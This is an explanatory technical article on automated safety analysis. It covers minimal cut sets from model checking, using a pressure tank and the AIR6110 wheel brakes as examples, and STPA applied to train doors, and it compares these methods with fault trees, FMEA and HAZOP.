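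The model has four faults, affecting the sensor, the timer, the empty-tank signal and the pump, so there are 16 combinations. Habermaier's version of the search checks 13 of them: the design without faults, four single faults, six pairs and two sets of three. It skips the other three because they contain both the sensor fault and the timer fault, and that pair was already found to cause the failure on its own. The method of Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues could stop earlier, after the pairs, because a single proof can then rule out all the remaining combinations.

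Stewart and colleagues' tool gets its cut sets from proofs of safety instead of traces. It looks for every minimal set of assumptions that proves the top event cannot happen. The tank has two such sets, one assuming only that the sensor works and the other only that the timer works. A set of faults makes a rupture possible only if it defeats both proofs, so it must include both the sensor fault and the timer fault.

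The probability of a rupture follows from the cut set. Suppose that, over some period, the sensor fault has a probability of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, and the timer fault has a probability of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. These values are only for illustration. If the faults are independent, the probability that both occur is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹

The probability of a rupture is one in a billion. Without the timer, the sensor fault alone would be a cut set, and the probability would be one in 10,000. The timer therefore makes a rupture 100,000 times less likely, as long as no common cause can disable both devices.

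If there are several cut sets, the program cannot always just add up their probabilities, because they may occur together. For two cut sets, A and B, the formula is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Habermaier also considers the hazard that the tank runs empty and cannot supply its users. This hazard has two minimal cut sets, each with a single fault: the sensor does not report that the tank is empty, or the pump does not work. If each had a probability of 10⁻⁴, the total probability would be 0.0001 + 0.0001 − 0.00000001, or 0.00019999. Overlaps are harder to track in longer lists, so programs can use a BDD to calculate the total without counting any combination twice.

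Engineers can then compare the result with a safety requirement. In Stewart and colleagues' model of the wheel brakes, the probability that all the wheels lock without a command must be below 10⁻⁹ per takeoff. The model checker found that a single fault in the pedal sensor could cause this by reversing the sensor's output. The model gives this fault a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5,000 times the limit. The researchers suggest adding a monitor that compares the sensor with the mechanical pedal, or using three sensors and taking the majority reading.

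### The order of events

A cut set lists only the faults. The trace shows step by step how they cause harm, which helps engineers check whether the scenario is realistic and decide where to interrupt it.

The order of faults can matter too. Habermaier and colleagues studied a railway crossing that communicates with approaching trains by radio. Several faults that were harmless at the same moment could be dangerous if they occurred one after another. A model checker can find such cases because it follows the system through time. For each minimal cut set, FSAP/NuSMV-SA can also work out whether some faults must occur before others and show the required order in a diagram.

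### When the list contains an empty set

Sometimes the model checker finds a trace that reaches the top event without any faults. The cut set is then the empty set, ∅. In that case the design itself is at fault, because the hazard occurs even though every component does what its designers specified.

A change to the pressure tank shows how this could happen. Suppose the designers add a calibration mode so that technicians can adjust the sensor while the system is running. In this mode, the controller does not act on the sensor's signals. Switching the mode on also resets the timer to zero. Each of these features might seem reasonable to the person who designed it, but together they allow the following trace:

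1. The pump starts, and the timer begins to count.
2. After 50 seconds, a technician switches on calibration mode. The timer goes back to zero.
3. A few seconds later, the tank is full. The sensor reports this correctly, but the controller does not act on the signal.
4. The pump runs for more than 60 seconds in total, and the tank ruptures. The timer has counted only about 10 seconds since the reset, so it has not fired.

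A model checker can expose this hidden interaction without anyone first suspecting that calibration might interfere with the timer. It tries every step the model allows, including switching calibration mode on at an awkward moment, and the trace shows how the features combine. It can find the interaction only if the model includes calibration mode and allows a technician to use it while the pump is running.

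As long as the tank can rupture without a fault, the empty set is the only entry on the list, because by definition a minimal cut set cannot contain a smaller cut set, and every set contains the empty set. The combination of a faulty sensor and a faulty timer is still dangerous, but it no longer appears.

Engineers therefore have to repair the design and run the search again. Suppose they stop the calibration mode from resetting the timer. The timer now stops the pump after 60 seconds even during calibration, so the empty set disappears from the list. But the timer fault alone now appears as a new entry, because the controller does not act on the sensor during calibration and the timer is the only protection. The first search could not have shown this weakness because the larger flaw hid it.

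For this reason, Stewart and colleagues recommend checking the design without faults before adding any. Bozzano and Villafiorita treat the faults in a cut set as the cause of the top event only if the top event cannot happen without them.

Habermaier describes a real case from the Elbe Tunnel in Hamburg. When the tunnel gained a fourth tube in 2002, it also got a system to keep vehicles that were too tall out of the older tubes, where they might hit the ceiling. The system used light barriers, which could detect a tall vehicle but not its lane, and overhead detectors, which could identify the lane but could not distinguish a tall vehicle from an ordinary truck. The controller had to combine their signals, keep count of the tall vehicles in one section of the road, and switch some sensors on and off at the right times. If it detected a tall vehicle heading for the wrong tube, it closed the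 tunnel.

Earlier analyses of this design had found that collisions were possible without any hardware fault. Even with all the hardware working, the system could also close the tunnel when there was no danger. Engineers proposed several alternatives with extra sensors, but these could introduce new problems. Habermaier therefore built S# models of the alternatives so that the program could search each one separately for collisions and false alarms.

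## How much of its own model can the search cover?

Each fault that engineers add to a model doubles the number of combinations, so n possible faults give 2ⁿ combinations. The A320 hydraulics model had 11 faults and 2,048 combinations. A model with 261 faults has about 3.7 × 10⁷⁸, far too many to check one at a time. Checking small sets first delays the problem. The 261 faults form 33,930 pairs and about 2.9 million sets of three, but 9.7 billion sets of five.

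The program also has to work out what each combination leads to, and the number of states grows in the same way, doubling with every extra yes-or-no variable. Computer scientists call this state explosion. One model of an aircraft's wheel brakes has 1,482 state variables. Even if each could take only two values, they would allow about 10⁴⁴⁶ states. The system can never reach many of these, and a model checker handles huge groups of states at once, so you can't tell from the count alone how far a search will get.

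### A test on 94 aircraft problems

In 2015 Bozzano and colleagues ran nine search programs on 94 problems from aviation, each consisting of a model and a top event. Every program had one hour and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. The problems came from three sources:

- Eight concerned an aircraft's electrical system, with between 9 and 105 possible faults.
- Fifty-eight concerned designs for a future air traffic control system that NASA was studying, with 47 faults. The top event was that two aircraft came too close to each other.
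- Twenty-eight concerned the wheel brakes of a passenger aircraft, with 261 faults.

The table gives the number of problems that four of the programs finished.

| Program | Electrical (8) | Collision avoidance (58) | Wheel brakes (28) | Total (94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDs only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Bounded model checking, then BDDs | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| IC3 without layers | 8 | 48 | 0 | 56 |
| IC3 with layers and reused invariants | 8 | 58 | 6 | 72 |

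The last row shows the layered search from the previous section. Its basic form, without the reused invariants, also finished 72 problems but took about two and a half times as long. The researchers were testing their own method, but they published the problems and programs so others could repeat the comparison.

All the programs ran under the same limits, so the rise from 5 to 72 came entirely from better algorithms. The best program still failed to solve 22 problems, all about the brakes. These are hard partly because their answers are long. For one of them, the program had found 46,287 cut sets of four faults when its one-hour limit ran out, and it was still searching for more of that size.

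### Estimating the risk before the search ends

An unfinished search can still give useful limits on the probability of the top event. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound, which start at 0 and 1. The lower bound is the probability that at least one of the cut sets found so far occurs, so it rises with each new set. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the combinations shown to be harmless. It falls when the program finishes a layer, having shown that every combination up to that size is harmless unless it contains a cut set on the list.

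Suppose the pressure tank could have only the sensor fault and the timer fault, with the earlier illustrative probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. In the first layer, the program finds that neither fault alone causes the failure. Only the pair is left to check, so the upper bound falls from 1 to 10⁻⁹, while the lower bound stays at 0. In the second layer, the program finds that the pair does cause the failure, and the lower bound rises to 10⁻⁹ too.

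For the loss of all wheel braking, one of the unfinished problems, the bounds developed like this:

| Largest size completed | Time | New cut sets | Lower bound (× 10⁻¹⁰) | Upper bound (× 10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 seconds | 6 | 4.499980 | 47.856863 |
| 3 | 28 seconds | 627 | 4.505204 | 4.536823 |
| 4 | 97 seconds | 629 | 4.505205 | 4.505223 |

The program spent the rest of the hour on sets of five and found 38,950 of them, but neither bound changed in the published figures. The search was practically complete for calculating the probability after a minute and a half, but it came nowhere near listing all the ways to lose the brakes.

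The bounds were much further apart for another top event, in which all the wheels lock without a command during takeoff. The upper bound was over three million times the lower one. But the upper bound was only about 4 × 10⁻²², so the uncertainty would hardly matter to an engineer who trusted the fault probabilities.

### Five versions of a brake system

The brake problems come from AIR6110, a worked example that the standards body SAE published in 2011. In the example, engineers design the brakes for an imaginary aircraft with 300 to 350 passengers. Their first version has one hydraulic circuit and one control unit. The second has two of each. The third replaces the two control units with a single unit that has two channels, which is cheaper and easier to maintain. The fourth corrects a flaw in the hydraulics.

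In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), a team that included Boeing engineers, rebuilt these versions as formal models. Their most important finding came from simple checks on the models, before they generated the long lists of cut sets. In the second version, the accumulator, which stores hydraulic pressure for emergencies, sits after the valve that selects between the two circuits, so a fault in it can apply the brakes without a command. AIR6110 reports this problem only in the third version, so its engineers had compared control units on a design that already had the flaw. The team added a fifth version to show that the flaw could have been corrected one step earlier.

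They then asked the program for 3,150 fault trees, one for each combination of five versions, 15 top events, seven selections of faults and six limits on the size of the cut sets. With up to ten hours and 30 gigabytes for each tree, it finished 3,089, or 98 per cent. The team had made many of these searches easier by including only some of the faults or limiting the size of the cut sets. For the fourth version, with every fault included and no limit on size, the program finished 10 of the 15 trees.

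In the fault trees, the first version always had at least as many single faults that could cause a top event as the other versions. But it had a lower probability of accidentally braking one wheel, because the faults responsible were in different components. The second and third versions had identical fault trees, so in the model, putting both control channels into one unit made no difference to safety.

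### What has improved since

Programs based on IC3 have become faster. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025) describes one that won two tracks of a 2024 hardware-checking competition. Some of its speed comes from a SAT solver adapted to IC3. *Deeply Optimizing the SAT Solver for the IC3 Algorithm* (2025) reports that, with that solver, the program solved 392 problems from two competitions. With CryptoMinisat, a strong general-purpose solver, it solved 364 and typically took almost five times as long. The large gain in speed led to only 8 per cent more solved problems, as one would expect if difficulty grows exponentially.

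Researchers now also use machine learning to guide the search. *A-IC3* (2026) applies it to the step in which IC3 generalises from one bad state to a group of them. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the program's rules of thumb in advance, and checks the results with proofs and traces.

These projects all concern hardware, where the program usually answers one yes-or-no question. The layered search relies on IC3, so it should benefit too, but competition results do not show how many of the 22 unfinished brake problems a current program could solve.

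Some newer tools look specifically for cut sets. *Fast-MCS* (2026) tests one on communication networks with 11 to 40 nodes. The tool is a few seconds faster than an older method on the larger networks and slightly slower on the small ones. These networks are much simpler than the brakes, since a link either works or does not.

Another approach is to simplify the model so that it describes only how failures spread. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues did this in *Efficient Analysis of Cyclic Redundancy Architectures via Boolean Fault Propagation* for systems with several copies of each component, including those with looped connections, and reduced the running time. Their 2025 paper, *Towards a Unifying View of Fault Propagation Analyses and Notations*, adds time intervals to such models, so that engineers can specify the shortest and longest delay before a failure spreads. But someone or some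 other program must first work out how the failures spread.

Outsiders cannot easily measure progress on real designs because companies keep their very large fault trees confidential. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) therefore tests its method on large trees made by joining copies of ten published ones at random. Speed on these artificial trees may not carry over to real ones.

### Four assumptions that simplify the list

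Certain assumptions about faults make cut sets easier to calculate and read, but each of these assumptions can also hide a dangerous failure path.

Engineers commonly ignore cut sets above a certain size because many independent faults are unlikely to occur together, but this can mislead. For the top event in which all the wheels lock, the brake study lists no cut sets of up to five faults and a probability of 0, which it marks as only a lower bound. The test on 94 problems seems to include the same model, since the numbers of smaller cut sets match for several other top events. In that test, the program also searched for sets of six faults and found 13,689 for the wheel-lock event. These were extremely unlikely, but a large set can matter if its faults are common. Five independent faults with a probability of one in ten each occur together once in 100,000 times, which is a thousand times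 as often as two with a probability of one in 10,000 each.

Most programs also assume that an extra fault never prevents the hazard, and the layered search relies on this assumption. It always holds in a standard fault tree, which has no way to express "not", as *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) explains. But Bozzano and colleagues point out that in a circuit, two inversions can cancel out. In the earlier example of a circuit that adds two bits, if both inputs are 0 and one is inverted, the circuit adds 1 and 0 and gives the wrong answer, 1. If both are inverted, it adds 1 and 1, keeps only the last binary digit and gives the correct answer, 0.

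Treating the harmless pair as dangerous usually errs on the safe side, because it makes the calculated probability too high. But it can hide a hazard in repairs. If both components have been faulty for months, the circuit seems to work, and a technician who repairs only one of them will cause the failure. The list includes each single inversion but doesn't show that a repair can produce one.

In 2015 the researchers described dropping this assumption as an open challenge. *The xSAP safety analysis platform* describes a tool from Fondazione Bruno Kessler that can now search with or without the assumption. Other tools handle "not" in different ways. According to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025), some treat the output of a NOT gate as certain, and tools can differ in both the scenarios they list and the probabilities they calculate.

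A cut set also leaves out the order of the faults, which mattered at the railway crossing. For example, a pump may have a backup and a switch that turns the backup on. A broken switch and a stopped main pump form the same cut set in either order. If the switch breaks first, the backup never starts when the main pump stops. If the main pump stops first, the backup is already running when the switch breaks, and no harm follows.

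A standard, or static, fault tree has gates only for "and", "or" and "at least a set number of these". *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) also analyses dynamic fault trees, which have extra gates for more realistic behaviour. Bozzano recommends the timed failure propagation graph for analysing delays. Each arrow in this diagram is labelled with a minimum and maximum delay and the operating modes in which the failure can spread. Engineers have used these graphs to study failures on the European spacecraft Solar Orbiter.

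The assumption with the largest effect on the numbers is that faults are independent. The estimate of 10⁻⁹ for a rupture of the pressure tank relied on it. Suppose a fire in the control cabinet can disable both the sensor and the timer, and that its probability is 10⁻⁶. The total is then approximately:

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹ = 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

A rupture is now about a thousand times as likely as it would be if the original faults were independent, even though the fire is rarer than either of them. If engineers add the fire to the model, the program lists it as a cut set with a single fault. Otherwise, the program lists only the pair of original faults.

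Both bounds for the loss of wheel braking assume that faults are independent, so they could agree closely and still both be wrong if faults share a cause. The second and third brake designs may also differ in their exposure to a shared cause, even though their fault trees are identical. Bozzano and colleagues note that the second design's control units can be in different places, whereas the third design's channels are in one unit, where a rare event could disable both. They left shared causes to a separate analysis. A shared cause also undermines the reason for ignoring large cut sets, since one event may produce five faults as easily as two.

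### Software and continuous physics

All the searches so far dealt with a finite number of states, so they would end given enough time and memory. A search might never end if the model includes software with unlimited memory, or quantities such as pressure that can take infinitely many values.

No algorithm can tell, for every control program, whether it will ever open a certain valve. If a checker could do this, someone could take any program that never touches the valve and add a final instruction to open it. The valve would then open only if the original program finished, so the checker could tell whether any program would ever finish. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no algorithm can do that for every program. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Similar results hold for many models that combine a switching controller with continuous physical quantities.

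A real computer has limited memory, so its number of states is finite. This helps little in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² states.

Undecidability means that no method works for every model, but a program can still settle many cases. For example, the condition that proved the pressure tank safe, that the pump never runs for more than 60 seconds at a time, also works if time is continuous. For some models, though, the program may search forever without finding a proof or a trace.

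Engineers deal with this in two main ways. They can limit the length of the traces, as in bounded model checking, but this leaves longer traces unchecked. They can also simplify the model. In the brake study, for example, hydraulic pressure is a whole number from 0 to 10, a wheel is either rolling or stopped, and almost every component reacts instantly.

A proof that a failure cannot happen in the simpler model also holds for the detailed one if the simpler model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the detailed model can do and possibly more. For example, a tank model might allow the pressure to jump from "low" to "high" at any moment. If even this tank cannot rupture, the detailed one cannot either. But some traces may be false alarms, which someone has to rule out. Bozzano and colleagues also tried a method of this kind on the brakes, checking each component against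 a statement of what it should do. It produced trees for all the main top events in a few minutes, but the trees included extra cut sets, and the researchers could not measure how far off the result was.

Other simplifications remove behaviour. The accumulator in the brake model never runs out of pressure, so the program cannot find a path in which repeated braking empties it, even with more computing power.

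### What a finished search proves

A search that has no size limit and runs to the end proves that, in the model, every combination of faults that can lead to the chosen top event contains at least one of the listed cut sets. If none of those sets occurs, no run of the model, however long, reaches the top event. If the list is empty, the top event is impossible in the model.

If engineers limit the search to combinations of up to five faults, the result leaves out any larger combination. With or without that limit, the result applies to only one top event.

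In one of the brake problems, the top event is that the first wheel does not brake when it should. In one hour, the program found all 13,222 cut sets of up to six faults, and the bounds on the probability agreed to 11 digits, but it had not proved that no larger cut sets remained. In the AIR6110 study, with a ten-hour limit and more memory, the program completed what appears to be the same search.

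## Can STPA be automated, and what does it find that failure-based methods miss?

Fault-tree generators and model checkers need a detailed description of how components behave or fail. STPA can start much earlier, with a sketch of who or what controls the system, but many of its steps depend on judgement, which makes it harder to automate.

### The four steps on a train door

*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) shows how to automate part of STPA. Its main example is the controller that opens and closes a train's doors. The analysis is the same whether the controller is a program or a member of staff.

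1. The analyst lists the losses and hazards. Thomas (2012), in an earlier report with the same title, gives three losses: someone falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or people cannot get out in an emergency. The hazards are that the doors close on a person in the doorway, that they open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and that people cannot leave during an emergency.
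2. The analyst draws the control structure. The controller sends commands to an actuator, which moves the door. Sensors report the door's position, and the controller also receives signals about the train's movement, its position and any emergency.
3. The analyst identifies the unsafe control actions. The controller has four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Opening the doors is unsafe while the train is moving. If the train has stopped in an emergency, it is unsafe not to open them, to open them late, or to stop opening them too soon.
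4. The analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. For example, the controller might close the doors on a passenger because it has registered the doorway as clear. A sensor may have failed or its signal may have arrived late, or the designers may never have included a sensor for this purpose.

The last explanation involves no broken part. The controller acts on its process model, its record of the train's state. In software this is a set of variables, and in a person it is a mental picture. If the record is wrong, a controller that works as specified can give a dangerous command.

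### Harm without a broken part

With STPA, analysts examine commands in context rather than looking for broken parts, so they can also describe accidents in which the equipment works as its designers intended.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, gives the example of a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor and were warming it up with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and produced gas. Meanwhile, too much liquid had collected in a separation vessel, so an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, part of the plant's exhaust gas system. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. According to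 Leveson, all the protective devices had worked as designed.

The operators had also added heat when the reactor was already too hot. They thought it was starting up too slowly, and nothing showed them how fast the temperature was rising. Like the designers, they believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

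In STPA, an analyst could write one part of this accident as "the protection system closes the gas outlet while the pressure in the reactor is rising". The command is unsafe in that context even if the outlet closes perfectly. But Leveson analysed the accident after it happened, so her analysis shows that STPA can describe such an accident, which is easier than predicting it.

Model checking can also find harm that occurs without any fault, as with the pressure tank's calibration mode. An STPA analyst can raise the same problem before a formal model exists, but has to judge whether the command would be dangerous.

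### A definition a program can use

Thomas found that STPA had no rigorous procedure, so analysts identified unsafe control actions case by case. He therefore defined an unsafe control action formally as a combination of four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co):

- SC is the source controller, such as the door controller.
- T is the type, which is either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action, such as the command to open the doors.
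- Co is the context, such as "the train is moving".

A context gives a value to each relevant variable, and the analyst derives these variables from the hazards. For the doors, the variables are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. Each variable has two values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 contexts. With four commands and two types, the door controller has 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 possible unsafe control actions.

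A program can list all 128 candidates without any knowledge of trains. Deciding which can cause a hazard is much harder to automate, because the program would need a complete and accurate model of every component, which engineers rarely have early in a project. Thomas therefore leaves this decision to people. He describes it as trimming, because the list already includes every candidate the chosen variables can express, and engineers only have to remove the harmless ones.

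When the controller does give a command, engineers also have to consider whether giving it too early or too late would be hazardous. Thomas adds columns to his tables for this.

### Sixteen contexts for one command

The table below combines Thomas's results for the command to open the doors. "Any" means the value makes no difference, so one row can cover several contexts.

| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Person in doorway | Contexts | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous not to open? |
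|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Any | Any | Any | 8 | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | Any | 4 | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Any | 2 | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | 1 | No | No |

The five rows cover all 16 contexts. Opening the doors is hazardous in ten of them, and not opening them is hazardous in five. In the remaining context, an ordinary stop with nobody in the doorway, neither is hazardous. Keeping the doors closed there may annoy passengers, but Thomas did not list inconvenience as a hazard.

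Timing matters in the second row. Opening the doors is the right response to an emergency once the train has stopped, but opening them more than a certain number of seconds later is hazardous.

People had to make some difficult decisions to fill in this table, and different decisions would produce a different table from the same 16 contexts. If there is a fire while the train is moving, passengers could fall out of open doors, but closed doors could trap them. Thomas marks only opening the doors as hazardous because the designers could let passengers escape into other cars and make the train brake automatically. He also assumes that if a person is caught in the door after the train has left the platform, the door should stay closed so that the person does not fall out, and the system should alert the crew.

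### From the table to requirements

Once people have marked the hazardous rows, a program can turn them into requirements. Thomas uses three functions, each of which is either true or false:

- HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when the controller gives the command in that context.
- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when the controller does not give it.
- R(SC, CA, Co) is true if the controller is required to give the command.

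For every hazard, controller, command and context, R must satisfy two conditions:

HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)

HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

The first condition forbids a command wherever giving it is hazardous, and the second requires it wherever leaving it out is hazardous. For the train doors, R must be false in ten contexts and true in five.

The conditions do not determine whether the doors should open at an ordinary stop. A controller that kept them closed at every such stop would meet all the safety requirements, but the train would be useless. Thomas therefore uses similar tables for the system's goals, and the program uses these to generate the requirement to open the doors at a platform. It can then also check whether a goal requires a command that the safety requirements forbid.

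Hazards can also conflict. If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, no choice of R can satisfy both conditions, because the controller causes harm whatever it does. A program can find such conflicts by comparing the tables, but resolving them usually requires a design change.

Thomas applied the method to a valve in a nuclear power plant that can isolate a steam generator from the rest of the steam system. If a tube in the steam generator ruptures, closing the valve helps keep radioactive water from spreading. But it also reduces reactor cooling, which is dangerous if the backup systems are inadequate. Thomas assumed that in this case it may be best to keep the valve open until operators can control the reactor by other means. He stressed that experts on the plant should review this assumption.

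The requirements can also become properties for a model checker. One of the requirements for the train doors is:

G(moving → ¬open)

G means "in every state", so the formula requires that the controller never command the doors to open while the train is moving. If engineers have a model of the controller, a model checker can test it against this rule. XSTAMPP, a tool from the University of Stuttgart, generates such formulas from STPA's context tables.

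Engineers then do not have to write each property themselves, but the model checker tests only the properties it is given. If an engineer wrongly marks a row as harmless, no property will forbid that behaviour.

### Larger tables

The door controller detects an emergency only indirectly. In a more detailed version of the example, Thomas replaces the four variables with ten sensor signals and other indications, including three speed readings, two platform sensors, and signs of fire, smoke and toxic gas. If each has two values, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, contexts.

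People specify how the detailed readings determine the original variables, such as which speed readings mean that the train has stopped, so they do not have to evaluate all these contexts again. The program then substitutes the readings into the smaller table. Thomas considers it unreasonable to ask engineers to read the result, so the program simplifies it into a short requirement they can review.

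Engineers can also write rules instead of filling in a table row by row. One rule for the nuclear plant's valve is that closing it while the support systems are inadequate could overheat the reactor, and this rule adds the hazard to eight of the table's 16 rows. A program can apply the rules and report any that contradict each other and any rows that no rule covers. Thomas reports that a few simple rules were enough to fill tables with hundreds of rows.

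A program can also help somewhat with loss scenarios. Suppose the doors stay closed when the train has stopped in an emergency. From the table, the program can infer that the controller may have wrongly registered the train as moving or missed the emergency. It can then suggest that the correct signal never arrived or that a false one did.

People usually have to explain why that happened. In Thomas's examples, an emergency sensor may no longer work after years without an emergency, gas from batteries may overwhelm it, or it may be the wrong type for the emergency. None of these causes follows from the 16 contexts.

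The table below shows how the work is divided.

| Part of the analysis | What people do | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Choose them | Use the list that people provide |
| Control structure | Identify the controllers, commands and feedback | Use the structure that people provide |
| Unsafe control actions | Choose the variables and values, and decide what makes a row hazardous | List the combinations, apply rules, simplify tables and find conflicts |
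| Loss scenarios | Find most of the underlying causes | Suggest wrong process models and faulty signals |
| Requirements | Resolve conflicts and review the results | Generate requirements and formal properties |

Researchers are now also trying to use language models for some of the work in the "people" column.

### Leveson's case against the older methods

Leveson argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on the outdated assumption that accidents come from component failures, or from deviations in operating conditions that lead to such failures. On that assumption, engineers could improve safety by making parts more reliable, adding spare ones and putting barriers between one failure and the next.

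Software does not wear out like a valve. Leveson writes that most losses involving software come from flawed requirements, so the program does what its developers intended, but that behavior is unsafe. A second copy of the program would do the same thing. Operators increasingly supervise automatic systems, and may make a harmful decision because they are confused about what the system is doing.

Thomas also wrote in a 2012 report that fault tree analysis gives people little help in finding causes, because it has no systematic way to identify the next event and no clear rule for when to stop. For example, he examined part of a fault tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system. It included cases in which the air traffic controller received no alert or believed the alert was false, but omitted the case in which the alert appeared and the controller did not notice it.

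This argument works best against methods that start from a list of broken parts. It applies less to sneak circuit analysis, which looks for harmful paths through working components, or to a model checker that searches the design without faults. Even a fault tree can include a working part that acts at the wrong moment, because the 1981 handbook defines "fault" broadly enough to cover it. Finding out how much STPA adds in practice therefore requires comparing actual analyses.

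### Comparisons with other methods

*Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) made an early comparison between STPA and a fault tree for TCAS II, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. The research organisation MITRE had drawn the fault tree, which had almost 300 boxes and a near collision in midair as its top event. Leveson, one of STPA's developers, considered it the best fault tree she had seen for a complex system with a lot of software.

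She reports that the STPA contained more unsafe control actions and explained their causes in more depth. One branch of the fault tree ended with the pilot making a wrong decision because of information on the traffic display. The analysts had marked it as a matter of human factors. The STPA continued past that point to cover what information might be missing or misleading, and why.

The STPA also covered conflicting advice from TCAS and the air traffic controller, which MITRE's tree did not include. Such a conflict contributed to the 2002 midair collision over Lake Constance. Leveson acknowledges that she already knew about the accident, so hindsight may have influenced her analysis.

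Leveson gives no count of the additional findings, and she was evaluating her own method. The comparison is also weak evidence about the notation itself, because MITRE's team had started from incorrect control actions, much as an STPA analyst would, and Leveson accepts that a fault tree could display much of the STPA's results. The main difference seems to be that STPA gave the analysts more guidance on which causes to look for.

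In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, who also developed XSTAMPP, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students used the methods to identify software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS. They received step-by-step instructions and wrote their results on paper, so that differences between software tools would not affect the comparison.

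STPA produced a wider range of safety requirements than the other two methods, but the students, who were inexperienced analysts, took longer to use it. The differences in the number of requirements and the time needed were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. This is better evidence than a single case study, but more requirements do not necessarily prevent more accidents, and the results may be different for experts.

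Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues used a wheel brake system to compare STPA with the standard safety process for civil aircraft. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had left out, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. As with TCAS, STPA's developers made this comparison themselves.

Researchers outside Leveson's group found much less of a difference. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) studied a car's collision avoidance system, which detects obstacles with sensors such as radar and a camera, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. They had already published an STPA of the system, and after carrying out an FMEA they concluded that the two methods gave "similar analysis results".

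Their FMEA covered software defects, interface errors, timing and security as well as broken hardware. For example, it could trace unwanted braking to a mistake in the software that determines brake pressure. This wider scope may explain why the results were similar, and it counts against Leveson's claim that attempts to extend the older methods to software have not succeeded in practice. But the earlier STPA may have helped the researchers know what to look for in the FMEA. Their comparison was also qualitative and covered only one system.

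Leveson considers Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the most useful comparison with HAZOP (hazard and operability study). In a HAZOP, a team checks a plant's design for deviations such as "no flow". An experienced team did a HAZOP of the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation, and recommended 436 actions. But the team missed that a gas supply valve had to be shut when another part of the plant tripped, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

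A separate team then applied STPA with less than half as many people and less than half as much time. It did not know about the fire, and the researchers gave it only information that had been available before the plant started operating. Both teams found physical problems, such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team identified the causes of the incident and the changes that would have prevented it. It also found missing control logic, missing feedback and possible conflicts between controllers.

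This is the strongest result for STPA because the analysts did not know the answer. However, the researchers chose a case in which HAZOP had already missed something important. A fair comparison would also need cases in which HAZOP had found the problem, to see whether STPA would find it too. Thomas also appears to be a co-author, so the study was not independent of STPA's developers.

Leveson herself says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. She adds that many published ones use simple systems and inexperienced STPA teams, which could make STPA look worse than it is. Together, the studies suggest that STPA helps analysts find problems with software, feedback and coordination, but they don't show how many of these a good analyst would miss with another method.

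### STPA also depends on what people draw

In 2004 Leveson argued that STPA has an advantage over fault tree analysis because it gives the analyst a set of criteria for identifying problems, while fault tree analysis depends on the analyst's imagination. But an STPA analyst also needs imagination to draw the control structure and choose the variables. If the diagram for TCAS shows the pilot and TCAS but leaves out the air traffic controller, it shows only one source of advice to the pilot, so the analyst has no reason to consider conflicting advice.

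Choosing the values can cause similar problems. Thomas points out that a door can be partly open, though "open" and "closed" may seem to cover every state. The detailed version of his train example has a different kind of gap, because it includes only fire, smoke and toxic gas, while the original variable "emergency" covers anything that requires an evacuation. A flooded tunnel would count as an emergency in the small table, but none of the sensors in the large one would report it, even though the program could still fill in all 1,024 rows.

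Even STPA's list of ways a command can be unsafe was once incomplete. The list in early applications omitted commands that last too long. Leveson's group added this category in 2011, after Thomas's more systematic procedure uncovered unsafe control actions that earlier analyses had missed.

A general description can sometimes protect analysts from their false beliefs. At Moerdijk, analysts who thought the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene would probably have left that reaction out of their model. They could still have included rising pressure as a variable and asked what would happen if the gas outlet closed, without needing to know where the gas came from.

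## Can language models name hazards that the system model leaves out?

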